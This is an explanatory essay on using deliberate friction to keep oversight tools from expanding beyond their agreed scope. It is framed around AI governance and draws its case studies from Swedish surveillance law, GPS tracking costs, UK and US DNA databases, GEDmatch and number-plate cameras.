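# Deliberate Friction as a Safeguard against Mission Creep in AI Oversight Tools

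## What mission creep and deliberate friction are

AI oversight tools are the technical and legal means governments and companies use to monitor artificial intelligence and, when they think it necessary, restrict it. Monitoring tools gather information about AI chips, training runs and how people use finished models. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, developers must notify the European Commission of any general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Licensing requires official permission before an activity can proceed. In China, for example, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service capable of swaying opinion. Shutdown mechanisms stop a system that is already running. The AI Act also provides for a "stop" button or similar procedure for high-risk systems.

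Mission creep, which scholars more often call function creep, is the gradual expansion of an oversight tool to uses that nobody agreed to at the start. For example, a register of very large training runs might begin as a way to find dangerous models early, then gradually come to serve tax inspectors, trade officials and anyone curious about what a particular laboratory is working on. Deliberate friction is one possible safeguard. Designers intentionally make the tool require more time, money, effort or consent to use or expand, so that doing so stays possible but becomes inconvenient.

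### Function creep

In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) found hundreds of publications a year that used the term but none that analysed it. By Koops's definition, function creep has occurred when the proper activity of a data-processing system changes in a way that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms* (2021), Arif Kornweitz mentions systems that control who may enter a company's grounds. An employer can also use such a system to record attendance or, in a pandemic, to check that workers wear masks and keep their distance. Each step looks like a small extension, but by the end a system for controlling entry has become a means of supervising staff. Koops calls this kind of change imperceptible because it looks linear and the people responsible do not acknowledge it as a change of kind.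 It is contestable because a change of kind calls for discussion, and none took place.

Koops also uses this to distinguish creep from innovation, which may alter a system just as much. Someone who says "function creep" objects to the new function and asks for the debate that others skipped. The word is pejorative, and using it is already part of the argument, since Koops notes that "creep" suggests slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness.

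Kornweitz thinks the term "creep" is misleading because it implies that somebody had the system under control beforehand. Face recognition and other algorithmic systems are built to be general-purpose, Kornweitz argues, so their owners will routinely repurpose them. Kornweitz's main example is the World Food Programme, which kept biometric data on aid recipients and announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared reprisals from the Assad government, although the Programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. The possibility of a new use put people at risk even though the system's function had not changed.

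It seems a stretch to call that case creep. But the objection is useful to designers because it suggests they are safer assuming that someone will want to repurpose the tool. Koops's definition still works as long as there is an approved scope to compare the later use with. An oversight tool usually has one, in the law or contract that set it up.

### Four ways a tool spreads

Mission creep can involve more than new purposes. A tool may also cover new people or gain new users, or the limits on its use may weaken while everything else stays the same. Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes examples of all four in Swedish surveillance law.

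Mission creep is clearest when a power is extended to more people. In the early 1970s, Sweden's Terrorist Act allowed the authorities, with a court order, to tap the phones of foreigners whom they believed to belong to a terrorist organisation but could not deport because of what awaited them at home. This usually affected at most three people a year. After the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the measure to Swedish citizens and refused, and another inquiry reached a similar conclusion in 1989. In 2007, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and those in Madrid and London, a new act gave the Security Service a much wider power of preventive surveillance. The government cited the old rules for foreigners as a precedent to argue that the new power was nothing out of the ordinary.

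New users gained access in a different way. When Sweden's signals intelligence agency gained the power to collect traffic from fibre-optic cables in 2008, a public outcry led the government to keep the police and the Security Service from directing the collection. Both were allowed to direct it in 2013. By 2022 the government was considering further preventive surveillance for a new purpose, countering organised crime. Legislators also weakened existing limits, a pattern Naarttijärvi calls safeguard rollback. In 2015, for example, they lowered the standard of suspicion for preventive surveillance.

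A single change can run along several of these lines at once. American states built prescription databases to show doctors what a patient was already taking. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, a paper on the design of medical records, the states later opened these databases to the police by statute, and in many places they now serve criminal investigations. The change gave the same records new readers and a new purpose.

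The Swedish and American expansions each rested on a statute that somebody had to draft and pass, so they do not fit well with a common description of function creep. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), for example, describes it as expansion without an explicit decision. These expansions were decided explicitly, but without an admission that the step was a large one. Requiring a formal decision for every extension therefore does not make a tool safe from creep, because the decision may come with an assurance that little is changing.

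Surveillance powers can also grow without anyone deciding to expand them. Swedish legislators treated metadata (records of who contacted whom, without the content) as fairly harmless, and Naarttijärvi found that they reused the same assessment almost word for word for decades. In the 1960s metadata meant the numbers someone dialled from a landline. Now it can show where a person's phone is from minute to minute, so the same legal permission allows much more intrusive surveillance.

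### Friction, prohibition and incapacity

Officials might search the register of training runs on behalf of the tax office, and prohibition, friction and incapacity would each guard against this differently. A prohibition is a rule against such searches. The register can still perform them, so the safeguard depends on people obeying the rule and on someone checking that they do. Friction keeps the search available but adds a step, such as giving a written reason each time or getting a colleague's signature. Incapacity means that the search is impossible, because officials deleted the company names after a month or never recorded them.

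European law relies heavily on prohibition. Under the General Data Protection Regulation's principle of purpose limitation, nobody may process personal data in a way incompatible with the purpose for which they collected it. Kornweitz points out that it is often unclear which purposes are incompatible, and that police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to override the principle in the name of national security. Incapacity avoids both problems, but it prevents good uses along with bad ones. For example, an investigator who needs to know, a year later, who trained a dangerous model will find nothing in the register.

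Friction is only worth having for its effects, a point Frischmann and Benesch (2023) stress in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*. They write about social media, where friction might be a delay before a post appears, a notice that prompts the user to deliberate, or a question that tests whether the user understands what a click will do. Much of that friction is meant to make people think. Friction in an oversight tool can do the same, but it also works more crudely, by making an unimportant use more trouble than it is worth.

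It matters a good deal whether friction applies to using a tool or to changing its scope. Friction on use makes each use of the tool harder, like the court order required for each Swedish phone tap. Friction on change makes it harder to widen the tool's scope, like the need for a new act of parliament before the authorities could tap anyone else. A tool can have plenty of one and little of the other. Sweden needed an act to give law enforcement agencies access to historical metadata in 2012, but that act let the agencies authorise their own requests. Prosecutors took over that task in 2019. The friction on change in the Terrorist Act kept its scope from widening through two inquiries in the 1980s, despite a prime minister's murder, but failed to do so after 2001.

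### When cost was the safeguard

Surveillance had accidental friction long before anyone proposed friction as a design choice. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which police had used a GPS tracker to follow a suspect's car for twenty-eight days. Justice Samuel Alito observed that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were practical. Following a car for that long would have required a large team, he wrote, so police would have done it only for an unusually important case.

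*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) supplies the figures that Alito did not give. Its estimates start from an FBI agent's pay, about $50 an hour with benefits. One agent on foot will soon lose the suspect or attract notice, so covert pursuit takes about five, placed so that somebody can follow whichever way the suspect turns. Using cars adds about $5 per vehicle per hour in running costs. A radio "beeper" hidden in the suspect's vehicle cuts the team to two agents in one car. A GPS device needs two agents for an hour to install it and another hour to remove it, plus a service fee of about $40 a month. A phone company can do all the tracking from its own network for a fee.

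| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit, five cars | $275.00 | $275.00 | $184,800 |
| Covert pursuit, five agents on foot | $250.00 | $250.00 | $168,000 |
| One car with a beeper | $113.33 | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10.00 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone company (T-Mobile) | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone company (AT&T) | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
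| Phone company (Sprint) | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

Over four weeks the five cars cost 770 times as much as the GPS device. After the *Jones* ruling, the FBI said it had about 3,000 GPS trackers deployed. Covertly following that many targets with five cars each would take 15,000 agents on duty at all times, and the Bureau had only 13,785 in total.

Bankston and Soltani build on the legal scholar Harry Surden, who argued that physical and technical obstacles work as unwritten rights, and that lawmakers can replace them with legal ones when technology removes them. Under the test they propose for courts, a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and constitutional protection should apply, if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper than the previous technique did. GPS fails this test, but the beeper passes because its hourly price, though less than half that of the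 cars, is well over a tenth of it.

Bankston and Soltani acknowledge that their figures are rough. The figures leave out equipment and the labour of reading the results, and the factor of ten is "admittedly somewhat arbitrary". The rule could also be criticised for punishing the police for being efficient, but Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome greater efficiency and oppose radical jumps in police power without new legal limits. No plausible correction to an agent's salary would close a gap of 770 to one, so these objections don't change the main point that a limit on surveillance had disappeared without any legislature repealing it.

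The table also shows that GPS tracking costs $240 whether the police use it for a day or for four weeks, because nearly all the effort goes into installing and removing the device. This matters for design because the police have to decide only once that a case is worth tracking by GPS, whereas with agents in cars, every further hour cost as much as the one before, and somebody had to keep deciding that the case was worth it.

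### Desirable inefficiency

If making a task easier removes a safeguard, a designer might make it somewhat harder again. Engineers already do something like this for other reasons. The stock exchange IEX sends every trade through thirty-eight miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) and reduces the advantage of the fastest traders. An iPhone makes its user wait after several wrong passcodes. Ohm and Frankle gathered such cases in *Desirable Inefficiency* (2018), whose title is their name for them.

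By their definition, a desirably inefficient system spends more time, energy or space than it needs to on a "basic problem" in order to solve an "enhanced problem". A machine can tell whether the basic problem is solved, but the enhanced one takes human judgement. With email, for example, a machine can check whether a message arrived intact, but whether it was spam depends on who is reading. In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a small puzzle for every message. This would be a minor burden for a person who writes a few dozen emails a day, but the puzzles would cost a spammer more than the messages earn, so the system could deter spam without anyone having to define it. The designer of an oversight tool has a similar problem, because software can't determine which searches are important enough, but making each search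 take extra time or effort can discourage some of the less important ones.

Ohm and Frankle want regulators to borrow the idea. Most rules either permit or forbid something, whereas deliberate friction can be adjusted by degrees. Instead of banning drones over part of a city, a regulator could require them to drain their batteries faster there, which would leave flight "possible but unlikely". Or the law could require every face recognition app to wait four minutes before it names anyone. That would frustrate a stalker trying to identify a passer-by but hardly matter to someone sorting holiday photographs. Ohm and Frankle concede that four minutes may be too short if the stalker is watching a child in a park, and suggest a longer delay.

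If a rule requires a drone to drain its battery by solving mathematical puzzles, its owner can work around the rule by having a laptop on the ground solve them and send up the answers. Ohm and Frankle notice this and propose physical burdens instead, such as flaps that increase drag. These are thought experiments, and nobody has tested whether determined owners could get around them.

### The arithmetic of a form

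For example, suppose an agency runs a monitoring database and requires staff to fill in a fifteen-minute form before each search. Over a year, staff have reason to run 1,000 very important searches and 100,000 that would each save someone about five minutes. They fill in the form for the 1,000 important searches, which takes 250 hours in total. They skip the other 100,000 because the form takes longer than the time each search would save.

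If the dropped searches were all harmless, the agency has lost their benefits in addition to those 250 hours. At five minutes for each of 100,000 searches, that is about 8,300 hours. The form is worth having only if the harm an average dropped search would have done, to the people in the database or to public trust in it, outweighs a little over five minutes of work. That is easy to believe for a search through someone's private affairs, but it may not be for a search of chip serial numbers.

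The form also discourages searches when the searcher doesn't want the answer badly enough to fill it in, though those searches are not always the least important. It deters people from searching just because it is easy. An official with a grudge will spend a quarter of an hour on the form, so in that case it is useful mainly for the record it leaves.

The form stops being a deterrent if it can cover a batch of 10,000 searches, because fifteen minutes of work then comes to 0.09 seconds per search. All 100,000 handy searches would need ten forms and two and a half hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours for separate forms.

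The friction in fact stops working much sooner. If a form takes *F* minutes and covers *n* searches, a search worth *v* minutes is worth making once *F/n* is less than *v*. With a fifteen-minute form and searches worth five minutes each, that happens when *n* is greater than three, so a form that covers four searches no longer deters them. An officer with a single important search still spends the full fifteen minutes. FBI staff ran batches of searches on intercepted messages.

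### What a designer has to settle

The form deters searches only because the person who wants the search has to spend a quarter of an hour on it. If an analyst can pass the form to a clerk, or to software that drafts a plausible reason, it still uses the agency's resources but no longer deters the analyst. A designer therefore has to work out who bears the burden, which may fall on someone outside the agency. Kornweitz discusses a proposal by the legal scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou for police AI systems that pause when a use may conflict with their purpose and wait for a human to clear it. Kornweitz objects that a pause can hurt the people whose data is in the system, for instance if the system has to run before they can get their documents.

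Forms of friction also differ in whether they increase with the number of uses. The phone companies in Bankston and Soltani's table unintentionally illustrate the difference. T-Mobile charged $100 for each day of tracking, so four weeks cost twenty-eight times as much as one day. Sprint charged $30 a month, so police had no financial reason to stop after the first day. Friction can also increase faster than use. On the iPhones that Ohm and Frankle describe, the first four wrong passcodes cause no delay, the fifth causes a delay of one minute, the sixth five minutes, the seventh and eighth fifteen minutes each, and the ninth an hour. A forgetful owner hardly notices these delays, but they stop a thief who has to try thousands of codes. An oversight tool could treat searches the same way, allowing the first few each day with almost no friction and requiring a director's signature for the hundredth.

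The hardest question is who can remove the friction. IEX could have produced its delay with a few lines of code, for much less money. It used cable instead, which gave its customers a delay that no one could alter from a keyboard and that an outside inspector could verify by tracing the wires. Ohm and Frankle suggest going further and putting such a box in a room that the regulator controls. But their working examples mostly restrain outsiders: the trader cannot shorten the cable, and the thief cannot rewrite the phone's software. An agency that searches its own database has both a reason to drop the friction and the power to do so, because it has to complete the form and also decides whether to require one. The friction will last only until the agency tires of it, unless removing it requires the consent of someone who does not benefit from the removal, such as a court, a legislature or a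 second keyholder.

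## Limiting who is recorded and what is kept: DNA databases

A forensic DNA database stores genetic records of known people so that police can compare them with traces from crime scenes. Its creators can limit whose records go in and how much genetic information is kept before anyone runs a search. The United Kingdom has used both limits. Parliament loosened them several times around when the national database opened in 1995, until an international court forced it to tighten them.

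### Profiles and samples

Police in England and Wales can swab the cheek of anyone they arrest for a "recordable" offence, which covers crimes punishable by prison and a few lesser ones such as begging. The cells on the swab, called the sample, contain the person's entire genome. A laboratory examines 16 places in the genome and produces a profile of 16 pairs of numbers and a marker for sex. The Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board, in *Supplementary content*, puts the chance that two unrelated people share a profile at less than one in a billion.

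Each number is how many times a sequence of two to six DNA letters repeats at one of the chosen places, and it varies from person to person. A pair such as 14,19 means fourteen repeats on the copy from one parent and nineteen on the copy from the other. These places lie in stretches of DNA that carry no instructions for making proteins. The Human Genetics Commission, which advised the British government, explained in *Nothing to hide, nothing to fear?* (2009) that a profile therefore reveals a person's sex but nothing else about their appearance or health. But a laboratory that still had the sample could infer eye colour or likely ethnic background.

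Choosing uninformative markers is a kind of incapacity, since nobody can find a disease in a list of repeat counts, and that limit has held. But close relatives share many of these counts, so the markers can reveal family ties, and police can search for the brother or father of someone who isn't in the database. By 2013 such "familial" searches had led police to suspects in 54 serious crimes and produced 38 convictions, according to the National DNA Database Strategy Board's *Annual Report 2012-13* (2013).

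Familial searching has stayed rare. The board that oversees the database must approve each search, and police ran 33 in 2012–13 and 39 in 2024–25, when the database produced 20,410 routine matches. The approval requirement looks like successful friction, although cost and staffing also hold the number down.

Changing the markers meets much less friction. Laboratories went from testing ten markers to sixteen in 2014, after the oversight board, whose chair is a police officer, authorised the new test kits. The Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board's *Annual Report April 2024 – March 2025* (2025) lists a further expansion to markers on the Y chromosome, which pass down the male line and which genealogists use to trace families. There are good forensic reasons for both changes. Sixteen markers yield more from a degraded trace, and Y markers pick out a man's DNA when a woman's masks it.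 Still, each addition makes a profile somewhat more informative.

### From convicted offenders to anyone arrested

British police got their powers to take samples from a 1984 Act, passed before anyone used DNA in criminal investigations. The Human Genetics Commission points out that this was the only time Parliament thoroughly debated the limits on these powers. Parliament later changed the limits one at a time.

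| Year | Law | What police could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Police and Criminal Evidence Act | Take a non-intimate sample without consent from a suspect in a serious crime, with a senior officer's authority; destroy it if no conviction followed |
| 1994 | Criminal Justice and Public Order Act | Take mouth swabs for any recordable offence and search the profiles against other crimes |
| 1997 | Criminal Evidence (Amendment) Act | Sample prisoners already serving time for certain serious and sexual offences, and people detained after an acquittal for insanity |
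| 2001 | Criminal Justice and Police Act | Keep samples and profiles from people whom courts acquitted or nobody prosecuted |
| 2003 | Criminal Justice Act | Take and keep samples and profiles from anyone arrested for a recordable offence |

A Royal Commission had recommended in 1993 that police be able to take samples for assault and burglary as well as for the most serious crimes. Parliament went further and included every recordable offence. The Commission also wanted mouth swabs classed as non-intimate so that police could take them without consent. The Police Foundation (2017) notes that Northern Ireland had adopted this looser definition five years earlier as an emergency measure against terrorism. The rest of the country then applied it to crimes such as burglary.

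The 2001 change is the most instructive for a designer. Until then, police had to destroy samples and profiles when no conviction followed, but an official inspection in 2000 found that they might have kept as many as 50,000 profiles that they should have destroyed. Parliament responded by abolishing the duty. By December 2003 the database held about 109,000 profiles from people who had been acquitted or whose prosecutions had been dropped, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 2003). The 2001 Act also weakened friction on use, because police no longer needed a superintendent's authorisation for an intimate sample (Privacy International, *UK DNA database includes the innocent and wrongly accused*).

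Official notes to the *Criminal Justice Act 2003* justify taking fingerprints and DNA on arrest as a way to stop wanted people from escaping under a false name. But the change also moved the decision about who went on file from a court to an individual police officer, who needed only reasonable suspicion. One person told the Human Genetics Commission that officers had started arresting people whenever they could, partly to get their DNA, where they would once have reported them for a summons. The Commission considered this hard to verify. If it is true, the friction of requiring an arrest mostly led officers to make more of them.

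By March 2007 the UK's DNA database covered 3.8 million people, and police had added 722,000 samples in a year, as ITPro reported in *UK DNA database biggest in world*. By the end of 2008 the database held more than five million profiles.

Each expansion needed an Act of Parliament, but that friction didn't stop the database from growing, because the government openly wanted a bigger one and had the votes to get it. Removing a record, meanwhile, involved severe friction. An innocent person had to show "exceptional" circumstances to the chief constable who owned the record, and police guidance told chief constables to refuse every first application automatically. Volunteers who gave a sample to help an investigation and agreed to its indefinite retention could never withdraw their consent.

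### The ruling in *S and Marper*

Two people from Sheffield, S and Michael Marper, challenged this system after police took their DNA in 2001. A court had acquitted S, a minor, and prosecutors had dropped the case against Marper. British judges sided with the police. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, Lord Brown called the benefits of the database "manifest" and the objections "threadbare". The judges also declined to treat samples differently from profiles, because police were not using samples in the wider ways that the campaign group Liberty feared. A court could reconsider if that changed.

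That is the wrong order for preventing mission creep, because the police will already hold millions of genomes by the time a court looks again. One of the British judges had raised the alternative of keeping the profiles without the samples, which would avoid the risk of unlawful use. The European Court of Human Rights quotes the passage in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008). Police did have some use for stored samples, such as checking the quality of a profile.

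The European court ruled for S and Marper in December 2008. It criticised the "blanket and indiscriminate" power to keep fingerprints, samples and profiles from people who had not been convicted, and found that it violated their right to private life. The court mentioned several ways to narrow the power but didn't prescribe a replacement. These included time limits, different rules for minor offences and children, and an independent review of each retention.

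Britain could not realistically ignore this, because its own Human Rights Act obliged the government to comply. Ministers first proposed to destroy all samples but keep the profiles of unconvicted people for six or twelve years, depending on the offence. They also wanted the power to set these periods by regulation. In *Keeping the right people on the DNA Database*, the Open Rights Group (2009) objected that this power invited arbitrary changes and "mission creep". It argued that the limits belonged in primary legislation, which Parliament has to debate in full.

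The coalition government that took office in 2010 wrote stricter limits into the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Police may keep a convicted adult's profile indefinitely. If someone is charged with a "qualifying" offence, such as a violent or sexual crime or burglary, but not convicted, police may keep the profile for three years, and a judge can add two more. If police arrest someone for a lesser offence and the person is not convicted, they must delete the profile after searching it once against unsolved crimes, unless the person has an earlier conviction. Police must destroy every DNA sample within six months, even if the person was convicted, which goes further than the ruling because the ruling concerned only unconvicted people.

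A statutory list of offences is a weak limit if it is easy to extend. In October 2013, days before the new rules took effect, the government had already drafted an order to add seventeen entries to the list of qualifying offences. Many were older versions of listed crimes or closely related to them, such as offences under the Sexual Offences Act 1956, so the additions were probably reasonable. But they needed only secondary legislation, the easier route that the Open Rights Group had warned about.

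### What police destroyed

Laboratories destroyed 7,753,000 DNA samples between December 2012 and May 2013. The minister Brokenshire (2013) told Parliament in *Protection of Freedoms Act implementation and National DNA Database annual report* that the database's staff had deleted 1,766,000 profiles in four phases by the end of September 2013, including 480,000 from children. The first phase removed 504,000 profiles that had no matching entry in the police's main computer. Until 2005, police had routinely deleted records of cases that ended without conviction but kept the DNA profiles, so they held these 504,000 profiles without the records of why they were taken.

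Deletion is now automatic. The main police computer works out how long the law allows each profile to stay and sends the DNA database a delete message on the expiry date. Nobody has to remember the rule or apply for removal, and it is now the officer who wants to keep a profile who has to act.

Destroying the samples has proved the most durable of these limits. A future government could repeal the Act quickly, but to replace the samples it would have to find several million people and swab them again. Destruction also creates difficulties for the police. For example, when laboratories went from testing ten places in the DNA to sixteen, they could not upgrade an older profile without a fresh swab. Police can still keep samples that the defence may need to see in a criminal case, until that need ends. The Biometrics Commissioner, an independent official, monitors this exception. Without oversight,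 it would be the obvious way for a store of samples to build up again.

Deleting profiles has had a less lasting effect. The database peaked at 7,178,359 profiles before the deletions and fell to 5,716,085 by March 2014. By March 2025 it had grown to 7,404,888, more than at its peak. About 17% of these are duplicates, compared with 11.6% in 2013, so the database probably covers slightly fewer people than it did then. The Act changed who is in the database but did not limit its size. Convictions and formal cautions put adults on file permanently, and in 2024–25 police added 335,933 profiles and deleted 157,392.

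The database has also continued to gain new uses and users. In August 2012, three months after Parliament passed the Act, a change to police regulations led the database's staff to start checking applicants for police jobs. By March 2013 they had run more than 1,200 of these searches and found 35 matches. By 2025 the database had live connections to 27 European countries for exchanging DNA matches. The Act mainly controls how long profiles stay on file, which neither change affected.

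### Whether wider databases solve more crimes

Police argue that every extra profile is another chance to identify an offender. The North Carolina State Crime Laboratory says a larger database is likely to yield more matches. Its database of more than 450,000 profiles produced 641 matches in 2024–25. In Britain, the share of crime-scene profiles that matched someone on file rose from 45% in 2003–04 to 58.7% in 2008–09, the years when police began keeping DNA from everyone they arrested. In one case, police arrested Daniel Borger for a minor drugs offence in 2012, and his swab matched DNA from a rape in Bedfordshire twenty years earlier.

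The Borger case supports taking DNA on arrest, but it doesn't show that police need to keep it afterwards. Under the 2012 Act, police still search every arrested person's profile once against unsolved crimes, so they would catch Borger today. Permanent retention helps only when someone who was arrested but not convicted commits a crime later.

The deletions are the best available test of how often that happens. According to the National DNA Database Strategy Board's *Annual Report 2013-14* (2014), the database produced 37 matches to murders, 127 to rapes and 6,111 to other crimes between April and June 2014. The figures for the same quarter of 2013 were 37, 103 and 6,141. Staff had already deleted 1,136,000 of the 1,766,000 profiles by the end of April 2013, so this is not a clean comparison between the new system and the old one, although the minister responsible presented it as one. A fairer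 comparison starts from 2011–12, before any of these deletions, when the match rate was 61.1%. In 2013–14 it was 61.9%.

So police lost about a quarter of the profiles at the database's peak without a visible drop in matches. This is good evidence that the deleted profiles were much less useful to police than the average profile. It doesn't rule out a small loss that builds up over years, as people who would once have been on file commit their first detectable crime. The match rate has since risen to 65.7%, but the number of profiles has recovered and the tests have become more sensitive, so the rise is weak evidence about the effect of the deletions.

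The database as a whole also solves fewer crimes than its reputation suggests. In 2024–25 it produced matches for 0.3% of recorded crimes in the UK. The share was 3.4% for burglary and 26% for murder, manslaughter and attempted murder, where the police case for the database is strongest. A pilot study of several forces found that 28.3% of matches led police to consider the crime detected, while 53.1% ended in a decision that the evidence was insufficient. In another 12.1%, the person had a legitimate reason to be at the scene.

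### Asking permission to keep a profile

The 2012 Act also created a more ordinary kind of friction on use. If police arrest someone for a qualifying offence but never charge them, they must normally delete the person's DNA profile unless they apply to the Biometrics Commissioner and explain why they should keep it. The person can object to the application.

*Valedictory Report* (Whitelaw, 2026) records only 1,474 applications from police forces between October 2013 and March 2025. Before the Act, police had held 632,000 profiles from people with a single arrest and no further action. Many of those arrests were no doubt for offences too minor to qualify, but the requirement to apply has clearly ended routine retention. Commissioners had approved 993 of the applications submitted by the end of 2024 and refused only 208, so the work of applying seems to limit retention more than refusals do.

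It limits retention unevenly across police forces. London's Metropolitan Police made 826 of the applications. Greater Manchester made three in more than eleven years, and West Midlands Police made its first after January 2024. The distribution of dangerous suspects doesn't explain these differences. Whether police keep a profile depends partly on whether the local force has learned to fill in the form, which is why Whitelaw's office runs workshops on it.

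The procedure also needs a commissioner to decide the applications. The post was vacant from August 2024 to July 2025, and 234 applications were waiting when Whitelaw started. In national security cases, a chief officer first decides to keep the data, for up to five years at a time, and the commissioner reviews the decision afterwards. Police may lawfully hold the data until that review, so the vacancy affected them little. The backlog of these reviews had reached 677 by October 2025.

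Automatic expiry has had more effect in national security cases, and the police have resisted it. Between January 2024 and March 2025, police lost data of possible counter-terrorism interest in 26 cases, mostly through administrative errors and missed deadlines, and they rated three of the losses as high-risk. While the commissioner's post was vacant, officials set up a process for chief officers to renew expiring cases before the commissioner had reviewed the previous decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then allowed police to keep data indefinitely for national security purposes when the person has an equivalent conviction abroad. This rollback of a safeguard is understandable, because users have a good argument for abolishing a deadline that can destroy something valuable by accident.

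### From convicts to immigration detainees in the United States

The American system, CODIS, links local, state and federal DNA databases through a national index run by the FBI. Congress authorised the index in 1994 to hold profiles from people convicted of crimes, crime scenes and unidentified remains. It now holds more than twenty million profiles. Its scope has expanded in much the same way as the British database's, but no court has reversed the expansion.

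Maryland began sampling people charged with certain serious crimes in 2009, under a law with a sunset clause. The state removed the clause, and the Maryland State Police report that collection continues, at a cost of $2,783,594.68 in 2025. The programme must still publish its annual costs, the demographics of the people sampled and the results of investigations. Critics can use this information, but publishing it does not force legislators to vote again on the programme, as the sunset clause would have.

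Maryland's law also led to the American counterpart to *S and Marper*, *Maryland v. King* (2013), in which the US Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold DNA sampling after arrest for a serious offence. The Court compared the sampling to fingerprinting. The cases were not identical, because Maryland had safeguards that Britain lacked in 2008, including destroying the sample if no conviction followed. Still, the British courts, the European court and the US Supreme Court considered similar practices within a decade and did not agree, which is a reason for designers to be cautious about relying on court review.

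The government extended DNA collection to immigration detainees under a power it had barely used for years. A federal law passed at the end of 2005 let it take DNA from people under federal arrest and from foreigners in federal detention. Rules adopted in 2008 allowed the Department of Homeland Security to exempt detainees when it lacked the resources to sample them, and the department exempted most. In 2020 the Justice Department removed that discretion through a new regulation. It didn't need a new law because Congress had already granted the authority. Until then, the cost of sampling had served as a safeguard by limiting collection, much as the cost of following a suspect's car once limited that kind of surveillance.

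The number of DNA profiles then rose quickly. *Raiding the Genome* (2024), a report from Georgetown University's law school, counted more than 1.5 million profiles added by Homeland Security. In 2025 the same group reported that border officers had also taken DNA from about 2,000 US citizens between 2020 and 2024, some of whom faced no criminal charge. Officials defend the collection as a way to identify people and link them to unsolved crimes. The researchers object that immigration detention is a civil matter and requires no suspicion of a crime.

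### GEDmatch and the power of a default

Police can also search DNA databases that they don't run. GEDmatch is a website where people upload results from consumer DNA tests to find relatives. Those tests cover hundreds of thousands of places in the genome, enough to detect distant cousins. In 2018, investigators used the site to identify the Golden State Killer, who had murdered at least thirteen people in California.

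GEDmatch then told its users that police could search for suspects in murders and sexual assaults. Within months its operators made an exception for a violent assault on an elderly woman in a Utah church. The case was sympathetic, but the exception broke the site's own rules, and users complained. In May 2019 GEDmatch excluded every existing profile from police searches unless its owner opted in.

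This works as a natural experiment because the same users faced a different default almost overnight. Before the change, police could search more than a million profiles. Immediately afterwards they could search practically none, and by November 2019 about 185,000 of 1.3 million users (14%) had opted in, the *New York Times* reported. Many of the others had probably stopped visiting the site or never saw the question, so they had not necessarily refused. Even so, the effect was large for so little friction, since opting in took only a few clicks.

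The default did not fully protect the profiles of people who had not opted in. In 2019 a Florida detective obtained a warrant to search the whole database, and GEDmatch complied within a day. In July 2020 hackers reset the site's permissions, which left all profiles open to police matching for about three hours. The Intercept reported in 2023 that some genealogists working with police had used a loophole to see profiles whose owners had opted out. GEDmatch could have prevented all three by deleting these profiles, but their owners could then no longer have used the site to find relatives.

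## Limiting how long records last and who can search them: number-plate cameras

Automatic number-plate recognition (ANPR) turns photographs of passing vehicles into searchable records. A camera has to photograph a car before software can identify its owner, so police can't restrict these records to suspects, as they can with DNA profiles. They can only limit how long a record lasts, what it may be used for and who can search it. Britain, Germany, the state of New Hampshire and the American company Flock Safety have set these limits very differently.

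### What the cameras keep

A roadside camera photographs each vehicle, and software finds the plate, converts it to text and adds the time and place. This record is called a read. A computer then compares the plate with a "hotlist" of vehicles that police are looking for (Maass, 2026, *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?*) and alerts officers if there is a match. If there is no match, the system can delete the read or store it.

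Almost every plate the cameras read belongs to a vehicle the police are not looking for. In the early 2010s, police in Bavaria scanned roughly eight million plates a month, and only 500 to 600 of them, at most about one in 13,000, belonged to wanted vehicles.

A hotlist check flags only cars that are already on the list when they pass the camera, but people can later search stored non-matches for reasons nobody had thought of at the time. After robbers shot the police officer Sharon Beshenivsky in Bradford in 2005, for example, detectives used plate reads to trace the getaway car. The same kind of records could show who parks near a mosque or an abortion clinic. A new user would need no new cameras or data for that purpose, only permission to search the existing reads.

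The number of plate reads stored is the number collected per day multiplied by the number of days the system keeps them. Flock's cameras add about 20 billion reads a month, according to Techdirt's *Flock Safety Decides To Implement A Few Changes* (2026). The table shows roughly how many reads would be searchable under different retention periods if every camera followed the same rule.

| System and rule | Reads | Kept for | Reads in store |
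|---|---|---|---|
| British police | 60 million a day | 1 year | 22 billion |
| Flock, old default | 20 billion a month | 30 days | 20 billion |
| Flock, new default | 20 billion a month | 7 days | 4.7 billion |
| Flock, if it followed New Hampshire's rule | 20 billion a month | 3 minutes | 1.4 million |

Short retention does not limit the hotlist, which can expand separately. A camera can delete every non-match within seconds and still flag whoever is added to the list. In 2005 police stopped John Catt, an eighty-year-old peace campaigner, on a drive to London because officers in Sussex had put a marker on his car after he attended protests at an arms factory. In the United States, the FBI's national crime database, which feeds many local hotlists, includes a file of people wanted for immigration violations.

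### Britain keeps everything for a year

Britain first used number-plate cameras to find stolen cars and protect against terrorism. The City of London installed them at its entrances in the 1990s after IRA bombings. By the mid-2000s police were also using them to catch uninsured drivers, and in 2006 they began pooling plate reads from across the country in a national data centre. The system received about 10 million reads a day in the late 2000s and about 60 million a day by the early 2020s, or roughly three reads a day for every two of Britain's around 41 million licensed vehicles.

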